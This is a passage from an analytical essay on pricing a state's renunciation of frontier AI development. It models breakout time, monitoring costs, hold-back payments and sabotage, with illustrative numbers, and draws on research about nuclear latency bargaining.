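Month 18.9 is therefore not a dependable basis for planning a treaty. The inverse relation between the response window and the monitoring required is more dependable, because it holds for any payoffs of the same general pattern, as long as findings arrive randomly at a steady average rate.

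The model also treats overtaking as decisive. A follower that advanced unnoticed for all 36 months would pass the leader's halted level. But in the same simulation, the leader would still be first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once in front, the follower has no one to learn from, and its own research is slow. Its breakout matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps militarily.

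This assumption fits a one-sided renunciation poorly. If the United States paid France and continued its own development, a weak follower could hardly overtake it. Gan calculates that the leader in the main example stays ahead if it devotes just 0.86% of its computing power to research on stronger models. The United States also could not answer a breakout by restarting development, because it would never have stopped. It might still worry that France would build a dangerous model or that other states would follow France out of the agreement, and it could respond by cutting off chips or payments. Early warning would still be useful, but latency would probably reduce the most the United States would pay by less than it does between close rivals.

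### What inspections give away

The model's monitoring cost covers only resources, such as staff and equipment. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by contrast, treat this cost as negligible next to the costs of arming and war, and argue that the main obstacle is what inspectors learn. Monitoring has to be close enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. The faster a state can arm, the closer the monitoring must be, and the harder it is to do both.

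Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still had the specialists to do so. Only very intrusive inspections could therefore make the United States confident that Iraq was complying. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive ones because it believed Washington would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman conclude that both countries would have been better off with a verified deal than with the conflict that followed.

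They also prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however quickly the state could arm. Similarly, in Gan's equations, if monitoring cost nothing, it would have no upper bound, and any response window longer than zero would be enough. Much of the discount for latency therefore reflects the cost of monitoring the renouncing state, and better verification could shrink it without removing any chips.

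AI data centres are sensitive to inspect because they may hold customers' records, military work and the developers' own secrets. Scher and Thiergart favour a less revealing method, which limits the data links between groups of chips so that each group can answer text queries but can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but wouldn't have to see any code.

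Keeping many sites also makes a renunciation harder to verify. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit their largest warships without inspectors because they could count the ships through espionage. Chips are easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine for one large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A country that kept many such sites would be more expensive to monitor and would have more secrets at risk. In a one-sided renunciation, the paying states would fund the monitoring, while the renouncing state would bear the risk to its secrets and raise its asking price.

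### A top price for each breakout time

Gan doesn't calculate a price for latency, but the inverse relation leads to a simple one. Start with what the paying states would give for a renunciation with no latency, and subtract the cost of deterring a breakout. Let t be the breakout time in months, and suppose the paying states need two months to respond, which leaves a window of t − 2. With illustrative values for the other two numbers, the top price is

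**W(t) = 120 − 200/(t − 2)**

The units are the same as for the asking price, where frontier AI was worth 100 to the renouncing state. The 120 is the most rivals would pay if that state kept no latency. The 200 sets the cost of monitoring, which is 200 divided by the window. The formula holds the temptation to break out constant, although a state would be less tempted if it stood to lose a large payment.

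The value of 200 assumes much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's main example, where a window of 6.89 months uses up the whole gain from cooperation. If that gain is 120, the equivalent value is about 827 (6.89 × 120). The last column of the table shows the resulting prices.

| Breakout time | Response window | Monitoring cost | Top price | Top price with Gan's monitoring cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
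| 4 months | 2 months | 100 | 20 | none |
| 6 months | 4 months | 50 | 70 | none |
| 12 months | 10 months | 20 | 100 | 37.3 |
| 24 months | 22 months | 9.1 | 110.9 | 82.4 |
| No latency | unlimited | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The paying states would offer nothing for a breakout time below about 3.7 months, or below 8.9 months with the more expensive monitoring. Above the threshold, the price climbs steeply and then levels off. Lengthening breakout time from six months to seven adds 10 to the most they would pay. An extra month adds 1.8 at 12 months and 0.4 at 24.

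In a mutual pause, the top price also falls even while everyone complies. If breakout time shrinks as it does for the follower in the main example, from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, the top price drops from 100 to about 90 and then to 67. A payment that was fair at signing would be too high two years later.

Uncertainty about the breakout time also lowers the price. Suppose France could break out in either six or 18 months, and only France knew which. To be sure of deterring it, the paying states would have to monitor as though it needed only six, so they would offer at most 70. If France could prove that it needed 18, they could offer up to 107.5. France could therefore raise the maximum price by more than half without dismantling anything, provided that the proof didn't expose secrets worth more than the increase.

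## When retained capacity raises the price

In both formulas so far, more latency means a lower price. Nuclear history suggests it could also raise the price, because governments have threatened to build a bomb and won concessions for not doing so. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, cites a 1975 CIA assessment of American allies that had tried this. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted more military help and firmer defence commitments, while Japan wanted Okinawa back. The agency expected such cases to become more common. By the same reasoning, France should get more for renouncing frontier AI if it has large data centres and experienced engineers, because its threat to go ahead would be more credible.

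The objection concerns capacity that a state already has when talks begin, while the discount applies to capacity it keeps under the agreement. Existing capacity can raise V, the value of frontier development, because development is worth more to a state that can do it quickly and cheaply. The discount takes V as given. A data centre that exists before the deal can therefore raise the price, but also lower it if the state keeps the centre afterwards.

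### Paying a state not to build

In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) models bargaining between a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would be worse off if it did. The bargaining has no final round, so in any period the rival can make a new offer and the state can start building.

*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post about an early version of the model, gives two reasons why the state wouldn't take the payments and build the weapons anyway. The state gets better terms in every period than it would without the threat, and it avoids the cost of the weapons.

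Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state could get concessions worth 10 a year from its rival without weapons and 30 a year with them. Building the weapons costs 120, which at an interest rate of 10% is equivalent to 12 a year forever, so a state that built them would net 18 a year. If its rival offers slightly more than 18 every year, the state does better by not building them. The rival has no reason to stop paying, because the state would then build the weapons and the rival would have to pay 30 a year.

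A single payment would not work. After receiving it, the state would again choose between 10 a year without weapons and 18 with them, and it would build the weapons. With recurring payments, the state refrains from building them only because it expects the next payment.

In a guest post on the same blog, Spaniel points out that a large enough offer removes the state's motive to build, whether secretly or openly. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on the rival seeing what the state does.

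### Three ranges of building cost

The rival could also go to war to stop the programme. Suppose war would leave the rival as badly off as paying 22 a year. It will then pay the state up to 22 a year, and fight if the state needs more.

| Cost of building | Equivalent per year | Payment needed per year | What the rival prefers |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50 | 5 | 25 | Force |
| 80 | 8 | 22 | Force or payment, equally |
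| 120 | 12 | 18 | Payment |
| 200 or more | 20 or more | 10 | No extra payment |

If building costs 200 or more, the state would stay out anyway, and the rival need not add anything to the 10 it already concedes. Between 80 and 200, the rival can pay the state not to build, and the payment gets larger as building gets cheaper. Below 80, the rival prefers force. If it can see the state building, the threat of war deters the state, which then gets no extra payment. If it can't see, the two may fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

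The state does best when building would cost it 80, at which point it receives 22 a year. A state that could build for 50 would be better off if building cost more. Duck of Minerva describes the ideal cost as low enough for the state to bear but high enough that it would rather not build.

Latency makes an AI breakout easier, so a state that keeps more of it moves up the table. The objection is therefore correct for the middle range, where more latency brings a larger payment. Beyond that range, the state would be so close to breaking out that its rivals would rather stop it by force than pay it enough to renounce frontier AI.

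### Sabotage instead of war

States could use milder kinds of force against French data centres, though a war over them is hard to imagine. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI powers to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to bring dominance. The methods range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

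A renouncing state could ask for less if its rival could use sabotage at a smaller loss than war. If sabotage left the rival as badly off as losing 14 a year, rather than 22 for a war, the rival would never pay more than 14. Payments would then occur only at building costs between 160 and 200.

This doesn't settle whether better means of sabotage would lead to fewer frontier programmes. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) describes the same difficulty for nuclear weapons. If the United States could fight a preventive war more cheaply, other states would have less reason to start a nuclear programme. But the United States would also be less willing to offer them anything for giving one up, which would make an agreement less likely.

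Sabotage also suits some pairs of states better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues have rival superpowers in mind. The United States would risk far more than a failed operation if it attacked the data centres of France, a nuclear-armed ally. An attack would also leave the engineers and their knowledge in place, so it might have to be repeated. Payment looks more attractive in that case than between enemies.

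### Threats that expire

Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a state whose rival cannot credibly go to war now but will be able to later. The state has to build weapons while it can, because it will get no concessions once the rival is ready to fight. Similarly, a country that was visibly improving its means of sabotage could push others to develop frontier AI sooner.

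The state may also lose its ability to build. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, finds that a deal can then fail because the rival cannot commit to paying far into the future. The rival would like to promise this, but it will stop paying once the state can no longer build. A state that foresees this may build instead of accepting the promise.

France would face this problem if it renounced frontier AI while the United States continued. Its engineers would fall behind, its threat to restart would weaken, and each year Washington might see less reason to pay. The ability to restart would therefore also protect France's payments, which gives France a reason to keep latency that the option formula leaves out. It might accept less latency if its payments were secured in some other way, such as by money already in a fund that the paying states could not take back without proof of a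 breach.

### What inspections change

Inspections can move a state from the top row of the table into the middle range. Spaniel argues in the guest post that inspections make building more expensive, because inspectors watch the cheapest sites and leave the state only worse ones. If this raised the cost from 50 to 120, the rival would prefer paying 18 a year to using force, and the state would gain by admitting inspectors. Inspectors at large AI data centres could similarly push a secret programme into small sites with slow connections between them.

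A state already in the middle range has less to gain. If inspections raised its cost from 120 to 160, the payment it needed would fall from 18 to 14 a year. Such a state might resist inspectors even if it had no secrets to protect.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, focus more on what rivals can see. If a rival can observe every decision to arm, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and peace holds. If it can't, neither side can safely follow a fixed policy. If the state never armed, its rival would never attack, so the state would be tempted to arm, but if it always armed, its rival would always attack and arming would be pointless. The state therefore sometimes arms and the rival sometimes attacks, even when the state has built nothing.

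In a guest post, Spaniel disputes that this explains the 2003 Iraq War, since Iraq had begun cooperating with inspectors and the United States ignored that cooperation. Debs and Monteiro, in a reply published with the post, point out that the chief inspector's reports remained ambiguous until the war began, and that Washington doubted it could detect a future weapons programme in time, even if Iraq had none then. They accept that bargaining over a programme deserves more study, but they think inspections prevent war mainly by providing information.

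Buying a state off can fail when its rival can't see the programme, because the rival may not know how much to offer. If the rival believed that building cost 120, it would offer 18 a year. A state that could build for 80 would turn this down, because building would leave it with 22. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* similarly concludes that when a rival is unsure of a state's ability to build, its best offer may leave some chance of the state building anyway.

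AI raises the same problem because breakout times are hard to estimate. Paying states could offer enough to persuade France even if it were as capable as they thought possible, but they would overpay if it was less capable.

### Why a modest threat may earn more

A threat is useful for bargaining only if a state can also promise not to carry it out. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that this promise becomes harder to make as a state gets closer to a bomb. A state bargains from its strongest position when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. After that, according to Volpe, "Less nuclear technology yields more net political rewards."

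Before that point, the threat is weak and others can still stop the programme. In the 1970s, South Korea tried to use contracts for a French reactor and reprocessing plant to keep American troops in the country. The United States threatened to end the whole security relationship, and South Korea had to cancel the contracts.

Beyond a certain point, more breakout capacity makes renunciation harder in two ways. A state with a short breakout time has to give up more equipment and accept closer inspection before others believe its promise. A mature programme also becomes valuable at home, so leaders are less willing to give it up. Japan avoided both problems in the 1960s by linking its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa while its ability to produce plutonium was only emerging.

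Volpe describes several ways to make the promise more believable. A state can leave its nuclear plants above ground, where others could attack them, or rely on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Japan's large reactor industry gave foreign suppliers this kind of hold over the country. France could do something similar by renting part of its computing power from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres open to outside scrutiny and far from cities, which would make it easier to threaten sabotage without endangering many people.

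AI has no threshold as clear as the first production of bomb material. The nearest equivalent might be the ability to train a model close to the frontier, which would show that a state had the engineers as well as the chips. But the frontier advances, so a state could reach that point and later drop below it without dismantling anything.

The historical evidence is also narrow. Volpe's earlier study includes only states that explicitly tied their nuclear programmes to demands, which excludes Argentina and Brazil, among others. His 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, covers Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, according to a New Books Network summary. Four cases can support the mechanism, but they can't show how much an extra month of breakout time is worth.

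### Early deals and late deals

The political scientists Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, which seems to conflict with Volpe's conclusion. A late deal has to be more generous, but it also has stronger enforcement, because cheating would lead to immediate conflict instead of only sanctions. They tested these predictions against the record of nuclear deals and found support.

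If a state expects a generous late deal, it may refuse an early one and continue its programme. Suppose rivals offer 40 now and would offer 80 in three years. The state would have to spend 10 on its programme in the meantime, and has a three-in-four chance of reaching that point without being stopped. With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, the late offer is worth about 52 today, or 42 after the cost of the programme, so the state should turn down the 40. The prospect of a late deal has raised the price of an early one to 42, even though the state has not yet built anything.

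Bas and Coe disagree with Volpe partly because they measure different things. Bas and Coe compare how much the deals give the state, while Volpe also counts what the state must do to make its promise believable. Near a breakout, a state might receive 80 but give up 40 in equipment and secrecy to reassure its rivals, for a net gain of 40. Earlier, with a more modest programme, it might receive 60 and give up 10, for a net gain of 50. The late deal would be more generous, as Bas and Coe find, but the early one would leave the state better off, as Volpe argues.

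Volpe's theory gives a state reason to stop early and bargain, while Bas and Coe's gives it reason to continue. The better choice depends largely on who has to make the state's promise believable. If rivals can threaten immediate conflict, their threat helps make the promise believable, and the state can wait for a better offer. If they can't, the state must provide the reassurance itself, and waiting makes that harder. France would probably have to provide its own reassurance because an American attack is so unlikely, while a late deal between the United States and China could rest partly on the threat of sabotage.

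### The hold-back

A state with a short breakout time may need more compensation even if it makes no threats. The asking price is enough to make a state sign, but the state must also prefer to stay in the agreement afterwards. Money it has already received doesn't affect that choice, because it keeps the money either way. Only payments it would lose by breaking out give it a reason to stay. The hold-back is the amount that must remain unpaid and forfeitable for the state to prefer staying.

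In the main example, frontier AI is worth 100 to the state while its rivals are also developing it. Suppose an immediate breakout would be worth 150 if the rivals had paused, because no one else would be advancing. With the same halving every 12 months as before, a breakout that takes t months is worth 150 × 2^(−t/12). If the state stays, it keeps its option to restart later, worth 50 × 2^(−t/12), and collects the unpaid amount, H. Staying is at least as good as breaking out if

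H + 50 × 2^(−t/12) ≥ 150 × 2^(−t/12)

which gives

**H ≥ 100 × 2^(−t/12)**

The total price must cover both the asking price and the hold-back, so the minimum price is whichever is larger.

| Breakout time | Value of a breakout | Option kept by staying | Hold-back | Asking price | Minimum price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 126.1 | 42.0 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 84.1 |
| 6 months | 106.1 | 35.4 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 70.7 |
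| 7 months | 100.1 | 33.4 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| 12 months | 75.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 24 months | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

At 12 months, the state asks for 75, and the paying states could pay 25 of it at signing. At six months, the state asks for 64.6, but withholding all of it would not prevent a breakout. The unpaid benefits and the state's option, worth 35.4, would total 100, while a breakout would be worth 106.1, so the state would sign and then break out. To prevent this, the paying states have to offer 70.7 and pay none of it at signing.

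The two amounts are equal at a breakout time of about seven months. When breakout would take longer than that, more latency lowers the minimum price, as the simple discount predicts. When it would take less, more latency raises the minimum price, because a quick breakout against paused rivals is so tempting. More latency also lowers the most the paying states will pay, so very short breakout times narrow the range of acceptable prices from both ends.

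This is another reason late deals might have to be more generous, and why a state near breakout finds it hard to reassure others. Such a state needs a large reward for staying in the agreement, even if it makes no demands and intends, when it signs, to comply.

The same problem can develop during a pause. In Gan's main example, the follower's breakout time falls from 12 months to 5.74 in two years. If the value of a breakout followed the formula above, the hold-back would rise from 50 to 71.8 over that time. A follower that had agreed to a total of 75 would then do better by leaving if it had already received more than about 3.

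### How far to trust the seven-month threshold

The threshold depends on how much a breakout against paused rivals is worth. If it were worth 120 instead of 150, the reversal would begin only below about three months. If it were worth 200, the reversal would begin below 12 months. No one can estimate this value well, because it depends on whether a temporary lead would bring lasting military or commercial control.

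If the rivals have not paused, the reversal can disappear. A breakout is then worth only 100 × 2^(−t/12), as in the original example, and the hold-back falls to 50 × 2^(−t/12). The hold-back is 35.4 at six months, 25 at 12 and 12.5 at 24, always less than the asking price, so more latency lowers the minimum price at every breakout time. France would face something closer to this case if the United States paid it to renounce frontier AI while continuing its own development.

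The calculation also assumes that the paying states can respond to a breakout only by withholding their payments. Suppose they could detect and stop half of all breakouts, leaving the state that broke out with nothing. With rivals paused, a breakout would be worth 75 × 2^(−t/12) on average, and the hold-back would fall to 25 × 2^(−t/12), or 17.7 at six months. Better monitoring can therefore replace a large part of the hold-back. Some monitoring is always necessary, though, because the paying states can't withhold money over a breakout they don't discover.

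### Building up before talks begin

If more capacity brings higher compensation, a state that expects to negotiate has a reason to acquire more first. In a chapter of Coe's thesis, Coe and Bas suggest that some states invest in nuclear programmes as much to get a better deal as to get the weapons. Volpe is more cautious, noting that countries don't pay for expensive nuclear projects merely to have something to trade. AI capacity is a cheaper bargaining chip, because a data centre can earn money from ordinary customers while its owner waits for an offer.

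Suppose a state's asking price is 75, its rivals' top price is 100, and the two sides would settle halfway, at 87.5. Before the talks, the state spends 10 on chips that it would have to surrender under the agreement. The chips raise its asking price by only 5, to 80, so they would be a bad investment if no agreement were coming. But they also alarm its rivals, whose top price rises by 30, to 130. The halfway point is now 105. The state has spent 10 to receive 17.5 more, and its rivals are paying to remove a danger that the prospect of talks helped to create.

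Offers to one state can also encourage others to build capacity. In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) argues for "buying out" the nuclear latency of American allies with incentives designed for each country. If the United States made similar offers for AI, countries without a frontier programme might start one so that they could be compensated for giving it up.

A baseline date could reduce this incentive. The parties would base compensation on the capacity each state had on a fixed day. A state would have to give up any later additions that exceeded the agreed latency, and it would receive no further payment for them. In the example, the price would stay at 87.5 and the state would lose the 10 it had spent. It would still do better by signing, because its asking price is only 80.

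The baseline date should fall before the negotiations became likely, since a future date would give states a deadline for buying more chips. Negotiators would need records of what each state owned on that date. Sales and export records could supply much of this for advanced chips but would contain little about engineers or training methods. The baseline should be used only to set the payment. If it limited how many chips a state could own, an ordinary expansion of hospital or business services could put the state in breach.

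The hardest part would be keeping to the rule. Once the state had bought the chips, its rivals would value an agreement at 130, so they would rather pay 105 than let the talks fail. A state that expected them to give in would buy the chips despite the baseline. The rivals could refuse more easily if many states were negotiating under the same rule, because if they made an exception for one, the others would demand one too.

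## Why the two sides value the same capacity differently

In the last example, the extra chips raised their owner's asking price by 5 and the most its rivals would pay by 30. Negotiators need to know what causes such a gap, because some causes make a bargain easier and others prevent one.

A large French data centre might serve hospitals and tax offices but have enough chips and engineers to train a forbidden model. An agreement could let France keep it or require France to close it. France values the centre at the compensation it would give up to keep it. The paying states value its closure at the extra compensation they would offer for it. Unless these two amounts are equal, both sides can gain from a trade. If France's amount is higher, France keeps the centre and takes less money. If the paying states' amount is higher, they pay France more to close it.

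Both figures in the price formulas depend on breakout time. They can differ even when breakout time is the same, because of purpose, information, relative position, shared danger and time.

### Insurance for one side, surprise for the other

France would value the centre for its civilian income and as insurance in case the agreement fails. Suppose the income is worth 8, in the same units as before. If the agreement has a 20% chance of failing, and having the centre ready would be worth 20 in that case, the insurance is worth 4 and the centre is worth 12 in total. The paying states are more concerned that France could train a forbidden model there before they noticed. If they put the chance of this at 10% and their loss at 60, closure is worth 6 to them.

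France should therefore keep the centre. If it accepts 9 less in compensation, it is 3 better off than if it closed the centre. The paying states are also 3 better off, because they save 9 and bear a risk worth 6.

The two sides could gain more by altering the centre. France would use its insurance openly, after a visible collapse, while a surprise breakout requires secrecy. Terms that slow a hidden restart more than an open one would therefore suit both. Limits on the data links between groups of chips might reduce France's income by 1 and the value of its insurance by 1, since engineers would have to remove the limits after a collapse. If the same limits cut the paying states' risk from 6 to 1, France could keep the centre and accept 5.5 less in compensation, and each side would be 4.5 better off than with closure.

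This works less well if France mainly fears that the paying states will stop paying. France would then want to be able to restart quickly against their wishes, and they would see that insurance as a threat.

### What only the owner knows

The paying states might get their 10% by multiplying a 20% chance that France is preparing a breakout by a 50% chance that it would go through with one. If France has no such plan, its government knows that the present risk is zero, and the whole 6 comes from the paying states' uncertainty about France's plans.

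A cautious government may plan for the worst plausible case instead of averaging the possibilities in this way. It would then put the chance at 50% and the value of closure at 30. It might pay France 20 to close a centre that threatened no one, and the closure would destroy 12 in income and insurance.

Nuclear history gives outsiders some reason for caution. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have ever been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Ten of them built nuclear weapons, another 17 had weapons programmes at some point, and only five had purely civilian programmes. In the paper's statistical analysis, alliances, long-standing rivalries and economic capacity explain which states acquire the technology, while energy needs generally don't. Those proportions would be a poor guide to data centres, which companies build mainly because customers pay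 for them, but a paying state that used them anyway would treat almost any large French site as a likely breakout programme.

The owner also knows what capacity it has hidden. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) contrasts Iran with Syria. Israel was confident in 2007 that a single site contained all of Syria's bomb-related capacity, because the programme was so undeveloped. Iran has mastered enrichment, so other governments can't rule out undiscovered enrichment plants. Similarly, engineers who can run one large data centre could run another, so the more skilled France's staff are, the harder it is for other governments to rule out a hidden second site.

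Neither side can know what a future French government will want. If each of the next four elections had a 10% chance of bringing in a government that wanted to break out, the chance of at least one such government would be 34%. Proof of the present government's intentions wouldn't change that figure. Whitlark and Mehta cite Taiwan, whose nuclear program has switched between energy and weapons.

### When a breakout costs others more than it earns

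In Gan's model of two AI powers, a country that breaks out unanswered ends up 0.7 better off than it would under cooperation, while its rival ends up 1.9 worse off. The rival would therefore pay up to 1.9 to prevent the breakout, and the first country would accept anything above 0.7 to refrain.

Extra spending on development accounts for 0.6 of the 1.2 difference. The other 0.6 comes from extra danger, because the risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 20% and the two countries together have 6 to lose. The shift in power adds nothing to the difference. Strategic control is worth 4, and the breakout moves half of it from one country to the other, so one gains 2 and the other loses 2. If development were free and safe, this transfer would be the only effect, and no payment could leave both countries better off.

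Rivals may also object to each other's gains. If each country counted half of the other's gain from the bargain as a loss to itself, the lowest acceptable payment would rise from 0.7 to 1.1 and the highest would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. If each counted all of it, the two limits would meet at 1.3, and neither country would gain from a bargain.

The United States probably minds a French gain much less than a Chinese one. It therefore has more room to agree with France on a renunciation than with China on a pause, even if the data centres are identical. Paying France in chips would reduce that room, because the chips would shift the balance between France and the United States.

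### Danger to everyone else

A state that restarts in a hurry may neglect safety, and a catastrophe would also harm other countries. Suppose a hurried French restart added one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost France 1,000 and all other countries 20,000. If the restart earned France 15, France would go ahead, because its own expected loss would be only 10, even though the other countries' expected loss would be 200.

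This difference strongly favours a bargain, because France would accept a little over 5 in return for sparing other countries a loss of 200. But if 40 countries each stood to lose 5, each would prefer to let the others pay, and France might receive nothing.

France may also disagree with the other countries about the danger. If its scientists thought a restart added only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, France would subtract 1 instead of 10 and ask for at least 14. If evidence then convinced France that the risk was higher, its price would fall. If evidence instead convinced the other countries that the risk was lower, France's price would stay at 14, but the amount they would be willing to pay would fall from 200 to 20.

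When only one side renounces frontier AI, the paying state creates the same kind of danger for others. If the United States continued frontier development, France would bear part of the risk without controlling it, and could reasonably ask for compensation or a say in safety standards.

### Patience and the life of the agreement

The first example assumed that both sides put the chance of failure at 20%. Suppose instead that France expects a 10% chance of collapse each year and the paying states expect 2%. France then puts the chance of collapse within ten years at 65%, and the paying states put it at 18%. If the centre would be worth 20 after a collapse, the insurance is worth 13 to France, but the paying states think it should be worth only 3.7, so they may think France's demand is a bluff.

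The same disagreement can support a bargain. The paying states could promise France 20 if the agreement collapses, with a third country holding the money. France would then close the centre for 8, its civilian income. The paying states would expect to spend 11.7 in total, compared with 21 if they paid for France's insurance in advance. A refusal could also suggest to France that the paying states privately expected to leave the agreement, since they would then not want to make the promise.

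Differences in patience have a similar effect. A government that discounts the future at 3% a year counts a loss of 60 in ten years as about 45 today, while one that discounts at 15% counts it as about 15. If the paying government is impatient, it would therefore let France keep more capacity in return for a small saving now.

Both governments might welcome such a bargain and leave the risks to their successors. Fuhrmann points out that the United States eagerly supported Iran's nuclear programme from the 1950s until the revolution of 1979, although American officials recognised the long-term risk. The diplomatic benefits came immediately, before the danger emerged under a different Iranian government.

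An impatient owner is also harder to deter. As Gan notes, discounting makes late detection matter less to a state that breaks out, so deterring it takes more monitoring. An impatient France might accept less money to sign, but the paying states would have to spend more on monitoring it.

### Facts in dispute and interests in conflict

Some of these differences would disappear if both sides saw the same evidence, including each other's government files, but others would remain.

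| Difference | What shared evidence could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | How France uses the centre | France wants a quick restart after a broken promise, and the paying states don't |
| Information | Present plans and hidden sites | The intentions of future governments |
| Relative position | How large a lead a breakout would bring | Which country gets the lead |
| Shared danger | How much risk a restart adds | Who pays to avoid it |
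| Time | How likely the agreement is to last | How much each government cares about later years |

Reassurance can settle factual doubts at low expense if an honest state would lose little by giving it and a dishonest one would lose a lot. Suppose inspectors asked to read the centre's computing records. By agreeing, France might lose 1 in privacy if it were honest, but 15 if it were preparing a breakout, because the inspectors would find the preparations. If the paying states offered 4 more to a France that agreed, an honest government would gain 3 by accepting, and a dishonest one would lose 11 and so refuse. The paying states would spend 4 to remove a risk they had valued at 6. They would learn nothing from a written promise, because either type of government could make one without losing anything.

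Some evidence suggests that openness helps reassure other states. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, argue that a nuclear programme with both civilian and military uses leaves other states unsure of its owner's intentions. Whitlark and Mehta report from their joint research that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states with open programmes. Japan, for example, received substantial military and economic assistance after 1972. But Washington may also have offered cooperation to discourage these states from building weapons.

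If a breakout were worth 25 to France and cost the paying states 20, they would not pay the 25 that France needed, and no amount of openness would change that. They would have to change what a breakout was worth, for instance by improving their response until France could expect only 10 from it. A payment between 10 and 20 would then suit both sides.

Gan cites work by economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas showing that conflict can occur even when neither side is mistaken about anything, because an advantage won today also brings benefits later. If breaking out left France 8 worse off in the first year, but the lead then gained it 1 a year, France would lose over five years and gain over ten. A paying state that knew all of this would have good reason to worry if France cared enough about the later years.

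Reassurance from one country may also be irrelevant to a rival that fears another country. Fuhrmann gives the example of North Korea before its first nuclear test in 2006. Even perfect proof that South Korea would never build a bomb would hardly have mattered, because North Korea was more worried about the United States. Similarly, proof of France's good intentions would give China little reason to stop frontier AI development.

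### Whether latency protects its holder

The insurance value of 4 assumed that the centre was useful to France only after the agreement failed. The centre would be worth more if latency also deterred other states from threatening France, and less if latency provoked them. Which effect latency has is disputed.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, tested whether nuclear latency serves as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip or attracts sanctions and preventive strikes. They counted a state as latent if it had enrichment or reprocessing facilities. Latent states were no less likely than others to become targets in military disputes and no better at forcing concessions, but they were more likely to face American sanctions. Mehta and Whitlark conclude that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They therefore expected the capacity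 Iran kept under the 2015 nuclear deal to bring it neither security nor influence.

Fuhrmann is more optimistic. In his theory, a state without a bomb can deter others in three ways. It can threaten to build one if they attack, threaten to build one and use it before the war ends, or let them suspect that it already has one. The first is closest to what France could do with AI, which is to threaten to resume frontier development if foreign suppliers cut it off.

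All three threats have weaknesses. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may hope to win or destroy the programme first. Carrying out the threat would also harm the state that makes it. And the threat may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants.

Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to work best under three conditions. Rivals must know that the state can produce bomb material, the stakes must be high enough for it to act on its threat, and it must convince others that it won't build a bomb unprovoked. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) identifies Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as best placed to meet these conditions, because all three can make bomb material and few observers think they are building bombs.

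In a December 2024 talk, Fuhrmann described tests of the theory using a new database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. One test measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. It compared the change after one rival acquired the technology with the change in similar pairs where neither did. The rivals' foreign policies became 8% to 12% more similar over at least the next six years if the new latent state showed restraint, but 10% to 32% less similar if it was racing towards a bomb.

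Other outcomes followed the same pattern. Latent states that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies among these restrained states eventually received more US troops. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

Fuhrmann argues that the results conflict because earlier studies, including Mehta and Whitlark's, looked for one answer when the effect depends on conditions. If 60% of latent states were restrained and became 10% closer to their rivals, while the other 40% became 15% more distant, the average effect would be zero. The studies also measure different things, and a state could win votes from a rival while Washington sanctioned it.

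Neither set of results proves that latency was the cause. The United States may impose sanctions on states it already distrusts, and a state may show restraint because its relations with a rival are improving for other reasons. A vote at the United Nations is also a much smaller concession for a government than backing down in a crisis.

Ford's point that the owner matters as much as the equipment has some statistical support. *When personalism matters* (2024) finds that latent states start more conflicts if a dictator rules with few checks from colleagues or institutions.

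If Fuhrmann is right, a state that wants latency for protection has a reason to disclose it, since a secret data centre can't deter anyone. Disclosure would also reduce the paying states' fear of surprise. A state that planned to break out in secret, or wanted others to suspect that it already had a forbidden model, would have a reason to hide its capacity. A state's willingness to declare a site is therefore some evidence of its purpose, although it could declare one centre to distract from another.

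Governments may value this protection even if it doesn't exist. Fuhrmann studied what leaders thought in ten cases and found that many believed in it. A secret Brazilian document from 1978, for example, stated that latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. If mistaken, such a belief could prevent a useful bargain. Suppose the centre is worth 12 to France, but France adds 5 for protection that the centre doesn't provide. France would then refuse to close it for less than 17, and paying states that valued closure at 15 would fail to reach an agreement.

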